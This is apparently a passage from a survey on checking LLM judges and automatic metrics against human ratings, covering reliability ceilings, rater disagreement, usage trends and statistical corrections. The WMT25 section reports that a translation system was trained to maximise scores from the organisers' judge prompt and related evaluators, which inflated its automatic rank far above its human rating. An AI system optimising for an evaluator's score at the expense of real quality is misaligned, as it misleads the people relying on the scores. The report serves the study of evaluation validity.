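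Researchers need a task with known answers to show that one group of raters is more accurate than another. *LongEval* (2023) asked people whether a long-form summary contained a planted error. Crowd workers with good records on Amazon Mechanical Turk were right 62% of the time, and freelancers with professional writing experience were right 90% of the time. Agreement among raters, measured by a version of kappa for several raters, was 0.15 for the crowd workers and 0.71 for the freelancers. Finding a planted error is a narrower task than rating coherence, but the result makes it risky to assume that any careful reader is a suitable rater.

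Researchers still rely heavily on crowd workers because they are fast. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024) cites a project in which five crowd workers produced 7,000 annotations in a day, an average of about one every 20 seconds per worker if they worked eight hours. "Expert" is a loose term. In most studies of news summaries, it means someone with experience in summarisation or language technology, who may be no better than other people at judging what a newspaper reader needs. *LongEval* surveyed 43 papers on long-form summarisation and found that 16 did not specify what kind of rater they used.

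In translation, too, Markus Freitag and colleagues found in 2021 that professional translators ranked systems quite differently from crowd workers, and that some automatic metrics agreed better with the professionals. But Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, note that Bavaresco and colleagues found language models agreed more with non-experts than with experts over their 20 datasets.

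Of the 13 datasets Narayanan examined that researchers use to validate judges, only SummEval allowed a direct check. It had separate ratings of the same individual texts by two identifiable groups, along with the other information the test needs. Most of the rest had only one group of raters or had merged the ratings into a single score.

### The ceiling that rater noise puts on a correlation

Even one panel's ratings contain noise that no judge can predict, which limits how closely any judge's scores can correlate with them. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) defines this ceiling as the correlation that a perfect predictor would have with the human ratings.

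SummEval's relevance scores make a good example. Two experts' scores correlate at 0.453, so about 45% of the variation in one expert's scores reflects something the experts share, and the other 55% is particular to that expert. Averaging three experts keeps the shared part and divides the rest by three. The shared part then makes up 0.453/(0.453 + 0.547/3), or 71%, of the variation in the average. This share is called the reliability of the panel. With R₁ for the reliability of one rater and k for the number of raters, the general formula is

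Rₖ = kR₁ / (1 + (k − 1)R₁)

ceiling = √Rₖ.

For relevance, the ceiling is √0.713, or 0.845. If a second panel of three similar experts rated the same summaries, their average ratings should correlate with the first panel's at about 0.71, the square of the ceiling. A perfect judge would do better than a second panel because it adds no noise.

| Dimension | Reliability of one expert | Reliability of three | Ceiling | Qwen2.5, 32B | Share of the ceiling |
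|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.559 | 0.792 | 0.890 | 0.568 | 64% |
| Consistency | 0.900 | 0.964 | 0.982 | 0.605 | 62% |
| Fluency | 0.727 | 0.889 | 0.943 | 0.433 | 46% |
| Relevance | 0.453 | 0.713 | 0.845 | 0.594 | 70% |

Qwen's correlations for relevance and consistency are almost the same, but its correlation for relevance is closer to the maximum possible. Noise in the human ratings can't be the main reason judges have stayed near 0.5 on SummEval, since the table shows that a perfect judge would reach at least 0.85 on every dimension.

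These ceilings are probably somewhat too high, because the formula assumes that raters' errors are independent, and the experts could copy one another's mistakes in their second round. The experts' alpha before that round was 0.41. Using it as the reliability of a single expert gives a ceiling of 0.82, still well above 0.55.

Papers sometimes compare a judge with a much lower standard than the ceiling, the correlation between one human rater and the rest of the panel. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) computes both and notes that with limited data a model may exceed either by luck. On SummEval's relevance scores, Qwen matches a typical expert by the one-rater standard but falls well short of the 0.845 ceiling. A judge can beat every individual rater without being especially good, because one person's scores are noisy.

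A high ceiling also doesn't show that the ratings measure the right thing. The crowd panel has a ceiling of about 0.91 on every dimension, higher than the experts' on coherence and relevance. Adjusting for noise would therefore make the crowd's ratings look like an excellent standard.

### Where people are certain

The ceiling is an average over all the summaries, but people agree completely on some and not at all on others. *Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) separates these two groups. The table shows Spearman correlations with SummEval's expert ratings for summaries that all three experts scored the same and for those they each scored differently.

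| Summaries | Share of all | ROUGE-1 | G-Eval | Mistral Large 2 | Claude 3 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence, same score | 12% | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| Coherence, three scores | 21% | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Relevance, same score | 14% | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Relevance, three scores | 19% | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.36 |

On relevance, G-Eval's lead over ROUGE-1 is much smaller for summaries the experts disagree about (0.12) than for those they agree about (0.31). On coherence, the lead is larger for the disputed summaries, 0.39 compared with 0.25. Some of the higher correlations may also come from a wider range of quality, because people agree most often on very good and very bad texts, which are easier to rank.

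Elangovan and colleagues go further, arguing from Krippendorff's alpha that model judges appear to match or beat human agreement mainly because of noisy items. On summaries whose relevance scores the experts disputed, the experts' agreement with one another was −0.09, and Mistral's agreement with their median was 0.32. On the undisputed summaries, the figures were 1.00 and 0.43. The 1.00 is true by construction, because this group includes only summaries on which the experts agreed, so the size of the gap between 1.00 and 0.43 is not very informative.

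Their simulation illustrates the point more clearly. If two people disagree about a yes-or-no label, a coin toss will always match one of them, so on such items a random judge agrees with people at least as well as they agree with each other. A random judge can be detected only on items where people agree.

In the 2025 translation test, Almaghout and colleagues found that about 60% of the translations meant to be in Egyptian Arabic were in Modern Standard Arabic. The human raters consistently scored these zero, and agreement among them was above 0.90. The language models gave the same translations high scores, despite an explicit instruction to score the wrong variety as zero, and their agreement with the human raters was negative.

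Elsewhere, the human ratings were often too inconsistent to serve as a standard. In eight of 44 combinations of language pair and text type, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with people significantly better than they agreed with each other, and in 20 it agreed significantly worse. But nearly all the alphas, whether between people or between Gemini and people, were below 0.667, a common threshold for drawing even tentative conclusions. Almaghout and colleagues therefore caution against concluding from the eight better results that a model can replace human raters. For Hindi and Thai, two rounds of human ratings hardly agreed at all, and Gemini agreed much better with one round than with the other. The researchers suggest using such differences to find rounds that need checking.

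### Which summaries are hard to judge

People and language models may also have trouble with different texts. Cong and colleagues studied this with a Rasch model, a method from educational testing. The basic version uses pupils' right and wrong answers to estimate how able each pupil is and how hard each question is. The version for ratings explains each score by the quality of the summary (q), the strictness of the rater (s), the difficulty of getting a high score on that dimension (d) and the difficulty of moving up from one point on the scale to the next (t):

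log( P(score c + 1) / P(score c) ) = q − s − d − t.

Suppose q is 1.5, s is 0.5, d is 0.2, and t is 0.3 for the step from 3 to 4. The right side is then 0.5, so a 4 is e^0.5, or 1.65, times as likely as a 3. For a stricter rater with an s of 1.5, a 4 is only 0.61 times as likely as a 3. Fitting the model to all the scores at once separates the quality of a summary from the leniency of its rater.

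Cong and colleagues fitted the statistical model separately to the human ratings and to the ratings of 17 open language models with 0.8 to 14 billion parameters. They measured how hard each summary was to judge on each dimension by averaging the distance between the actual and predicted scores. The table gives Spearman correlations between the two groups' results.

| Groups compared | Quality | Hardness |
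|---|---|---|
| All eight people, all 17 judges | 0.371 | 0.089 |
| All eight people, seven judges of at least 7 billion parameters | 0.408 | 0.039 |
| Three experts, the same seven judges | 0.688 | 0.092 |

Leaving out the crowd workers raises agreement on quality from 0.41 to 0.69 but barely raises agreement on hardness. The quality result confirms the effect of the panel with a different method and different judges.

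Difficulty also varied by dimension. Cong and colleagues called a case hard if it was above the median for its group. On consistency, 75% of cases were hard for the judges and 51% for people. On coherence, 35% were hard for the judges and 57% for people, while relevance and fluency showed little difference. This is probably because consistency requires checking each claim against the article, which small models do poorly, while coherence leaves people more room for personal standards. Features such as numbers and negations in a summary helped predict which consistency cases would be hard only for the judges, but the predictions were not very accurate.

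A summary counts as "hard" here, though, when its scores are far from the model's predictions, and the model gives each summary one quality for all four dimensions. An accurate but badly written summary, like the one with the words "caught on camera camera camera", will therefore count as hard even if every rater agreed on its scores. Cong and colleagues found that hardness correlated strongly with agreement among human raters (−0.83 to −0.87) but less strongly with agreement among the judges (−0.37 to −0.62). Hardness may thus measure somewhat different things in the two groups, which would itself reduce the overlap. The judges were also small models, and all of them used the same prompt.

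### When several ratings are defensible

Raters sometimes disagree because more than one rating is reasonable, not because of noise. Suppose a summary says that the bank's decision "surprised markets", while the article says only that some analysts had expected no change. A careful reader could call the summary consistent or inconsistent. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study what happens when raters have to choose one answer in such cases.

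Forcing raters to pick one answer discards information. If 60% pick "consistent", perhaps 60% accept only that answer and 40% accept only the other. Or perhaps everyone finds both answers reasonable, and 60% happen to pick "consistent". The recorded ratings are the same in both cases. In the second case, a model judge that also rates both answers as reasonable, but tends to pick "inconsistent" when forced to choose, will seem to disagree with the raters even though its assessment matches theirs.

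Models differ in how they settle such cases. Guerdan and colleagues prompted each model for a single rating and for all reasonable ratings. On SummEval's fluency scores, when a model's single rating was negative, the chance that its reasonable ratings also included a positive one ranged from 0.10 to 0.53 across models.

This can lead a developer to choose the wrong judge. On the same fluency scores, GPT-3.5 Turbo did best by one common measure of agreement, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the best estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points to the error of that estimate. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, the usual methods selected judges that performed up to 31% worse than those selected by Guerdan and colleagues' method. However, none of the datasets recorded which other ratings people would have accepted. Guerdan and colleagues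 had to simulate this under a range of assumptions, so the experiments show only how large the problem could be.

The simplest remedy is to add an option such as "maybe" or "tie" and tell raters when to use it. Alternatively, raters can mark every answer they find reasonable, but this takes more effort. For existing ratings, collecting both kinds of answer on a small sample may be enough. In the simulations, using 100 such items worked almost as well as using complete data.

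## Use in practice, and how to correct for an evaluator's errors

Reiter recalls that by 2010 researchers expected to see BLEU in a translation paper and ROUGE in a summarisation paper, and that human evaluation had become unusual at the field's main conferences. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) counted evaluation methods in 3,334 text-generation papers published at four conferences from 2020 to 2025. About 95% used automatic metrics. Fewer than 1% used a language-model judge before 2023, but 46% did in 2025. Judges are now more common than human evaluation, which fell from 51% to 43% over the six years.

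Evaluation practice has changed least in translation. BLEU appears in 81.5% of the translation papers and has remained the most used metric, with COMET second since 2022. Only 26% of translation papers used human raters, and hardly any used a prompted language model as a judge until 2025.

Yang and colleagues did most of this counting by running three open language models on every paper, and they checked the models' combined answers against human readings of 110 papers. The models and the human readers agreed on whether a paper used a language-model judge for 95% of those papers, so the rise in the use of judges is unlikely to be an artefact of the counting method.

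In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) screened 9,172 conference papers for work on longer generated texts, leaving out translation and code. Among the papers they found, the share that included human evaluation fell from 66% in 2024 to 43% in 2025, but the number rose from 573 to 872 because the topic grew so fast. The quality of that evaluation is often hard to assess, because only around half of the papers they analysed gave the raters' guidelines or a reason for rating the chosen dimensions.

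### How many researchers check their judge

In 2025, 46% of papers used a language-model judge, and Yang and colleagues found that 16% compared a judge with human ratings. If the 16% is also a share of all papers that year, about a third of the papers that used a judge tested it this way.

Over the six years, fewer than 8% of all the papers, or at most 266, compared a judge with human raters. A lack of human ratings explains only part of this, since 433 papers used both. At least 167 papers therefore used both without reporting a comparison, although some of them may have used the judge and the raters to assess different qualities.

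Reiter thinks that judges work well in some cases and not in others, and that many researchers use them without checking whether they work in their own case. He partly blames a research culture in which people feel pressure to publish a lot and reviewers often care little whether an evaluation is valid. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, likewise argue that researchers have adopted judges faster than they have tested them. Researchers had similar habits with automatic metrics before they began using judges. Schmidtová, Mahamood and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation*, surveyed how researchers use these metrics and found unsuitable metrics, missing implementation details and missing correlations with human judgments.

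### Two rankings of the same translation systems

The organisers of the 2025 translation conference ranked the same systems twice, by automatic scores in August and by human ratings in November. Comparing the two rankings shows what can go wrong when people rely on automatic scores. For most languages, the automatic ranking averaged scores from five evaluators: two prompted judges, which ran on GPT-4.1 and Command A, and the trained evaluators MetricX, XCOMET and CometKiwi.

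The organisers warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that the ranking might favour systems that use automatic scores to choose among their own drafts. Some participants had even used the organisers' judging prompt as a reward in training.

The automatic ranking put Shy-hunyuan-MT, a system with only 7 billion parameters, first in 15 of the 16 language pairs that human raters later covered. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system by human ratings, reaching the top group in 14 pairs. Shy-hunyuan-MT's range of possible ranks included first place in only two, English–Italian and English–Korean. It still did best in ten pairs among entries with open weights, public training data and at most 20 billion parameters.

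Kocmi and colleagues suspect that training explains the difference. The developers of Shy-hunyuan-MT had trained it by rewarding high scores from a larger version of XCOMET and from DeepSeek V3, which was given the organisers' type of judging prompt. The automatic ranking included evaluators closely related to both. The organisers averaged five evaluators to limit this kind of problem, but they acknowledge that trained evaluators' scores often rise and fall together, and that developers may also have tuned their systems on prompted judges.

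The two rankings differed most for Egyptian Arabic. In the table, the best automatic rank is 1, and ranks can be fractional. For the other scores, higher is better.

| System | Human score | Automatic rank | GPT-4.1 as judge | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 77.0 | 6.7 | 84.1 | 0.534 |
| Command A | 74.0 | 8.6 | 80.0 | 0.533 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.6 | 5.8 | 84.5 | 0.552 |
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 3.2 | 1.0 | 75.0 | 0.658 |

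Across the 18 systems that people rated for this pair, the automatic ranking has a Spearman correlation of −0.27 with the human scores. Using it to pick a system would probably have been worse than picking at random. The GPT-4.1 judge alone has a correlation of 0.74. It gave high marks to GPT-4.1's own translations, but the human raters also scored them highly.

Tuning can't fully explain the gap between automatic and human scores, because several other systems with good automatic ranks also scored below 5 out of 100 with human raters. Many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic. The GPT-4.1 judge did better than the average of all five evaluators, perhaps because its prompt named the target language, and averaging helped to hide its scores, which were the only useful ones.

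Automatic scores also determined which systems people rated. The organisers could pay for ratings of about 18 systems per language pair and chose them by automatic rank, after setting aside eight places for small open systems. The automatic result was final for systems that were not chosen. People might never have rated a system that wrote good Egyptian Arabic but scored badly with the trained automatic evaluators.

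### Testing a judge before relying on it

A developer who has human ratings for some texts can test a judge by correlating its scores with those ratings. The correlation needs a confidence interval, which is usually wide for rankings of systems. For example, if a metric's scores for 16 systems have a Pearson correlation of 0.5 with human scores, the standard formula gives a 95% interval of 0.01 to 0.80, so the metric could be nearly useless or very good.

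That formula assumes scores follow a bell curve. Deutsch, Dror and Roth's 2021 paper uses resampling instead. A program draws articles at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, until it has as many as the original set, and recomputes the correlation. After a thousand or more rounds, the middle 95% of the correlations form the interval. Redrawing only the articles shows how the metric might do on new articles with the same systems. Estimating how it will do on new systems requires redrawing the systems too, which widens the interval.

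A permutation test compares two metrics by swapping their scores on randomly chosen articles and checking how often the swapped data produce a gap as large as the real one. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) ran this test on all 465 pairs of 31 metrics in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, using English–German translations from 2022. When they measured each metric by its system-level Kendall's τ, only 196 pairs differed significantly. Many published rankings of metrics probably contain differences that this test would not find significant.

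Even a precise correlation doesn't show whether a judge can replace a human rater. Calderon, Reichart and Dror proposed the alternative annotator test for this in 2025. It needs at least three raters who have scored the same texts. The test leaves out one rater and checks whether the judge or that rater comes closer to the others' scores. Suppose rater A gives a summary 3, B gives it 4, C gives it 5 and the judge gives it 4. With A left out, the judge is on average half a point from B and C, while A is one and a half points away, so the judge is closer on this summary.

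Over all the texts, this gives two shares, one for how often the judge is at least as close as A and one for how often A is at least as close as the judge. The judge beats A if its share is significantly higher than A's share minus an allowance for how much cheaper the judge is. Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 0.2 when the raters are experts and 0.1 when they are crowd workers. The test then repeats the comparison leaving out B and C in turn, and the judge passes if it beats at least half of the raters.

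A pass means only that the judge is about as good as one rater. The result depends on the panel, since a judge that passed with SummEval's experts could fail badly with its crowd workers. A judge can also pass on average while favouring one system, which would distort a comparison between systems.

### Correcting an average

A developer can also keep the judge and correct its scores with a small set of human ratings. For example, a judge might give 10,000 texts an average score of 4.2. People and the judge then both rate another 200 texts of the same kind, chosen at random. If the judge's average on these is 4.3 and the human average is 3.8, the judge scores these texts 0.5 too high on average. Subtracting 0.5 from 4.2 gives a corrected average of 3.7 for the 10,000 texts.

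The correction removes the judge's bias but adds random error, because it is estimated from 200 texts. If the gap between judge and human scores has a standard deviation of 0.8, the error in the correction is typically 0.8/√200, or 0.057 points. Using the human scores alone, with a standard deviation of 1, would give an error of 0.071. But if the gap had a standard deviation of 1.2, the error in the correction would be 0.085, and the human scores alone would be more accurate.

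Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids that outcome by giving the judge a weight λ:

estimate = z̄ + λ(ḡ₂ − ḡ₁).

Here z̄ is the human average on the labelled texts, ḡ₁ is the judge's average on the same texts and ḡ₂ is its average on the unlabelled ones. The formula starts from the human average and adjusts it for chance differences in quality between the labelled and unlabelled texts. In the example, the judge scored the labelled texts slightly higher than the unlabelled ones (4.3 against 4.2), which suggests that the labelled texts happened to be slightly better. The estimate is again 3.7 with λ = 1, 3.75 with λ = 0.5, and the human average of 3.8 with λ = 0.

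For any fixed λ, the estimate is right on average however biased the judge is, because a constant leniency raises ḡ₁ and ḡ₂ equally and cancels out. The choice of λ affects only the random error. Let L be the number of labelled texts, σz and σg the standard deviations of the human and judge scores, and ρ their Pearson correlation. With so many unlabelled texts that ḡ₂ has practically no error, the variance of the estimate is

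(1/L)(σz² − 2λρσzσg + λ²σg²).

This is smallest at λ = ρσz/σg. Putting that value back into the expression gives

(σz²/L)(1 − ρ²).

The variance with human scores alone is σz²/L, so adding the judge multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ². Since variance is inversely proportional to the number of labels, adding the judge reduces the number of human labels needed for a given variance by a fraction ρ².

| Correlation of judge and human scores | Labels saved | Labels needed to match 200 without a judge |
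|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 182 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 150 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 102 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 38 |

A correlation of 0.5 with human ratings, typical for good judges on SummEval, reduces the number of labels needed by only a quarter, even when unlabelled texts far outnumber labelled ones. For a correlation of ρ, with L labelled and U unlabelled texts, the reduction is ρ² · U/(L + U). With 200 labelled and 800 unlabelled texts, a correlation of 0.5 would therefore reduce the number by 20%.

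The figures in Narayanan's study show that the saving depends heavily on the task and the raters. The largest Qwen2.5 model would save about 35% of expert labels for relevance and 19% for fluency, but less than 1% of crowd workers' labels on any dimension. Tiwari's Llama judge would save only about 8% because its scores correlate weakly with human ratings. The fact that it scored answers 23 points too high wouldn't affect the saving.

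### Which evaluators save the most labels

Developers usually want to know the difference between two systems rather than the average score of one, so Gao and colleagues apply the same formula to differences. For each input, they subtract one system's human score from the other's, do the same with the evaluator's scores, and correlate the two sets of differences. They average the squared correlation over all pairs of systems, which gives the share of labels that the evaluator saves in a typical comparison.

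The savings in translation are small. All the evaluators in the table except GEMBA-MQM use a reference, and the MetricX row gives the best reference-based version of MetricX in each test.

| Evaluator | English–German, 2022 | English–Russian, 2022 | Chinese–English, 2022 | English–Chinese, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX | 15.5% | 13.5% | 9.1% | 11.5% |
| COMET | 14.0% | 10.2% | 9.3% | 14.9% |
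| GEMBA-MQM | – | – | – | 9.0% |
| BERTScore | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.2% | 11.3% |
| chrF | 2.7% | 2.0% | 1.0% | 3.7% |
| BLEU | 1.3% | 1.4% | 0.5% | 0.3% |

A version of CometKiwi that is not in the table had the largest saving in any of these columns, 18.6% of human ratings on English–Chinese. On English–German, BLEU would save a developer only about 13 human ratings in a thousand, although its system-level Pearson correlation there was 0.685. Averaging over more than a thousand inputs raises that correlation.

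Differences between two systems' scores are also harder to predict than single scores. Averaged over all evaluators and pairs of systems, the correlation with human scores was between 0.27 and 0.43 on the six datasets, while the correlation with differences in human scores was between 0.17 and 0.25. Some inputs are probably hard for every system, and giving lower scores on those inputs improves an evaluator's correlation for single scores but not for differences.

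Gao and colleagues checked the predicted savings by repeatedly drawing small samples and finding how many labels a comparison actually needed. Across evaluators, predicted and actual savings correlated at 0.86 to 0.99. The agreement isn't perfect because very different systems need few labels to compare, which leaves fewer to save than when the systems are close.

Having people rate both systems' translations of the same inputs can save more labels than any of these evaluators, because the difficulty of an input largely cancels out. On English–German, using different inputs for the two systems raised the variance of a human-only comparison by an average of 128%, so keeping the inputs the same saves more than half of the labels, compared with 15.5% for MetricX. On English–Chinese, the variance rose by only 16%, perhaps because the inputs varied less in difficulty or the ratings were noisier.

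### What happens without the correction

The same experiments show the danger of using an evaluator alone. Gao and colleagues treated each full set of human ratings as the truth and drew samples of 20 to 200 labelled and 800 unlabelled inputs, a thousand times for each size. Intervals based only on GEMBA's scores were very narrow and contained the true difference about 30% of the time, instead of the intended 95%. The corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than intervals from human scores alone.

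The correction can be unreliable with very small samples, though, because the best λ is unknown and the program's estimate of it is unstable when few texts are labelled. In simulations with 20 labels and no real difference between two systems, a standard significance test reported a difference in up to 12.3% of trials, rather than the intended 5%. A permutation test, which randomly reverses the sign of each input's differences and recomputes the whole estimate, stayed near 5%. This test assumes that the differences are spread symmetrically around their average, and it misses more real differences, but it is the safer choice with a few dozen labels.

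The correction also assumes that the labelled texts are a random sample of the texts being evaluated. If a developer sends only doubtful cases to the raters, the measured bias will reflect only those cases. A new system needs new human ratings because a judge may score one system's texts too high and another's too low, for instance by giving higher scores to text like its own. If only the judge changes, the old human ratings can be reused, but the new judge has to score all the texts again.

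The ratings used for the correction must also come from people. Reiter points out that crowd workers may now use language models to do the rating, in which case the correction would move the judge's average towards another model's ratings. Even when people do the rating, Gao and colleagues do not count disagreement between raters as a separate source of error.

### When the judge is no better than the system

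Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved a limit on such savings in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (2025). When answers are either right or wrong and the judge is no more accurate at the task than the model it grades, no correction method can save more than half of the human labels.

For example, suppose a model and its judge each get 90 of 100 yes/no questions right but make their mistakes on different questions. The judge grades each answer by comparing it with its own, so it marks 20 answers as wrong, ten correctly and ten by mistake. The squared correlation between its marks and the truth is 0.44, so using the judge can reduce the number of labels needed by at most 44%. As both become more accurate, this limit rises towards 50% but never exceeds it. If the model and judge instead make the same ten mistakes, the judge marks every answer as right and doesn't reduce the number of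 labels needed.

A more accurate judge can save more. If it gets 95 questions right, and its five mistakes again fall on different questions from the model's, the saving rises to 63%. But developers often want to evaluate a model that is stronger than any judge they have, and then the limit applies.

This limit applies only loosely to summaries, because coherence is a matter of degree and it may be easier for a model to notice an unsupported claim in someone else's summary than to write a perfect one. Most of the evaluators here are also held back more by their own low correlations than by the limit. A judge needs a correlation of about 0.71 to save half of the labels, and few of those tested on summaries or translations come close.

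Corrections of this kind don't help with individual texts. They can show that a judge's scores are half a point too high on average, but not which summaries it overrated. Reiter gives the example of a medical system whose output is good in 99.9% of cases and harmful in the rest. Its average score would be excellent, and a random sample of 200 texts would contain no harmful ones about 82% of the time.

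Good test scores may also fail to predict how a system does in use. Reiter describes a 2026 randomised study by Andrew Bean and colleagues on health advice. Language models did well when given a written medical scenario directly or tested with a simulated patient, but much worse with real people, who often explained their problems confusingly.
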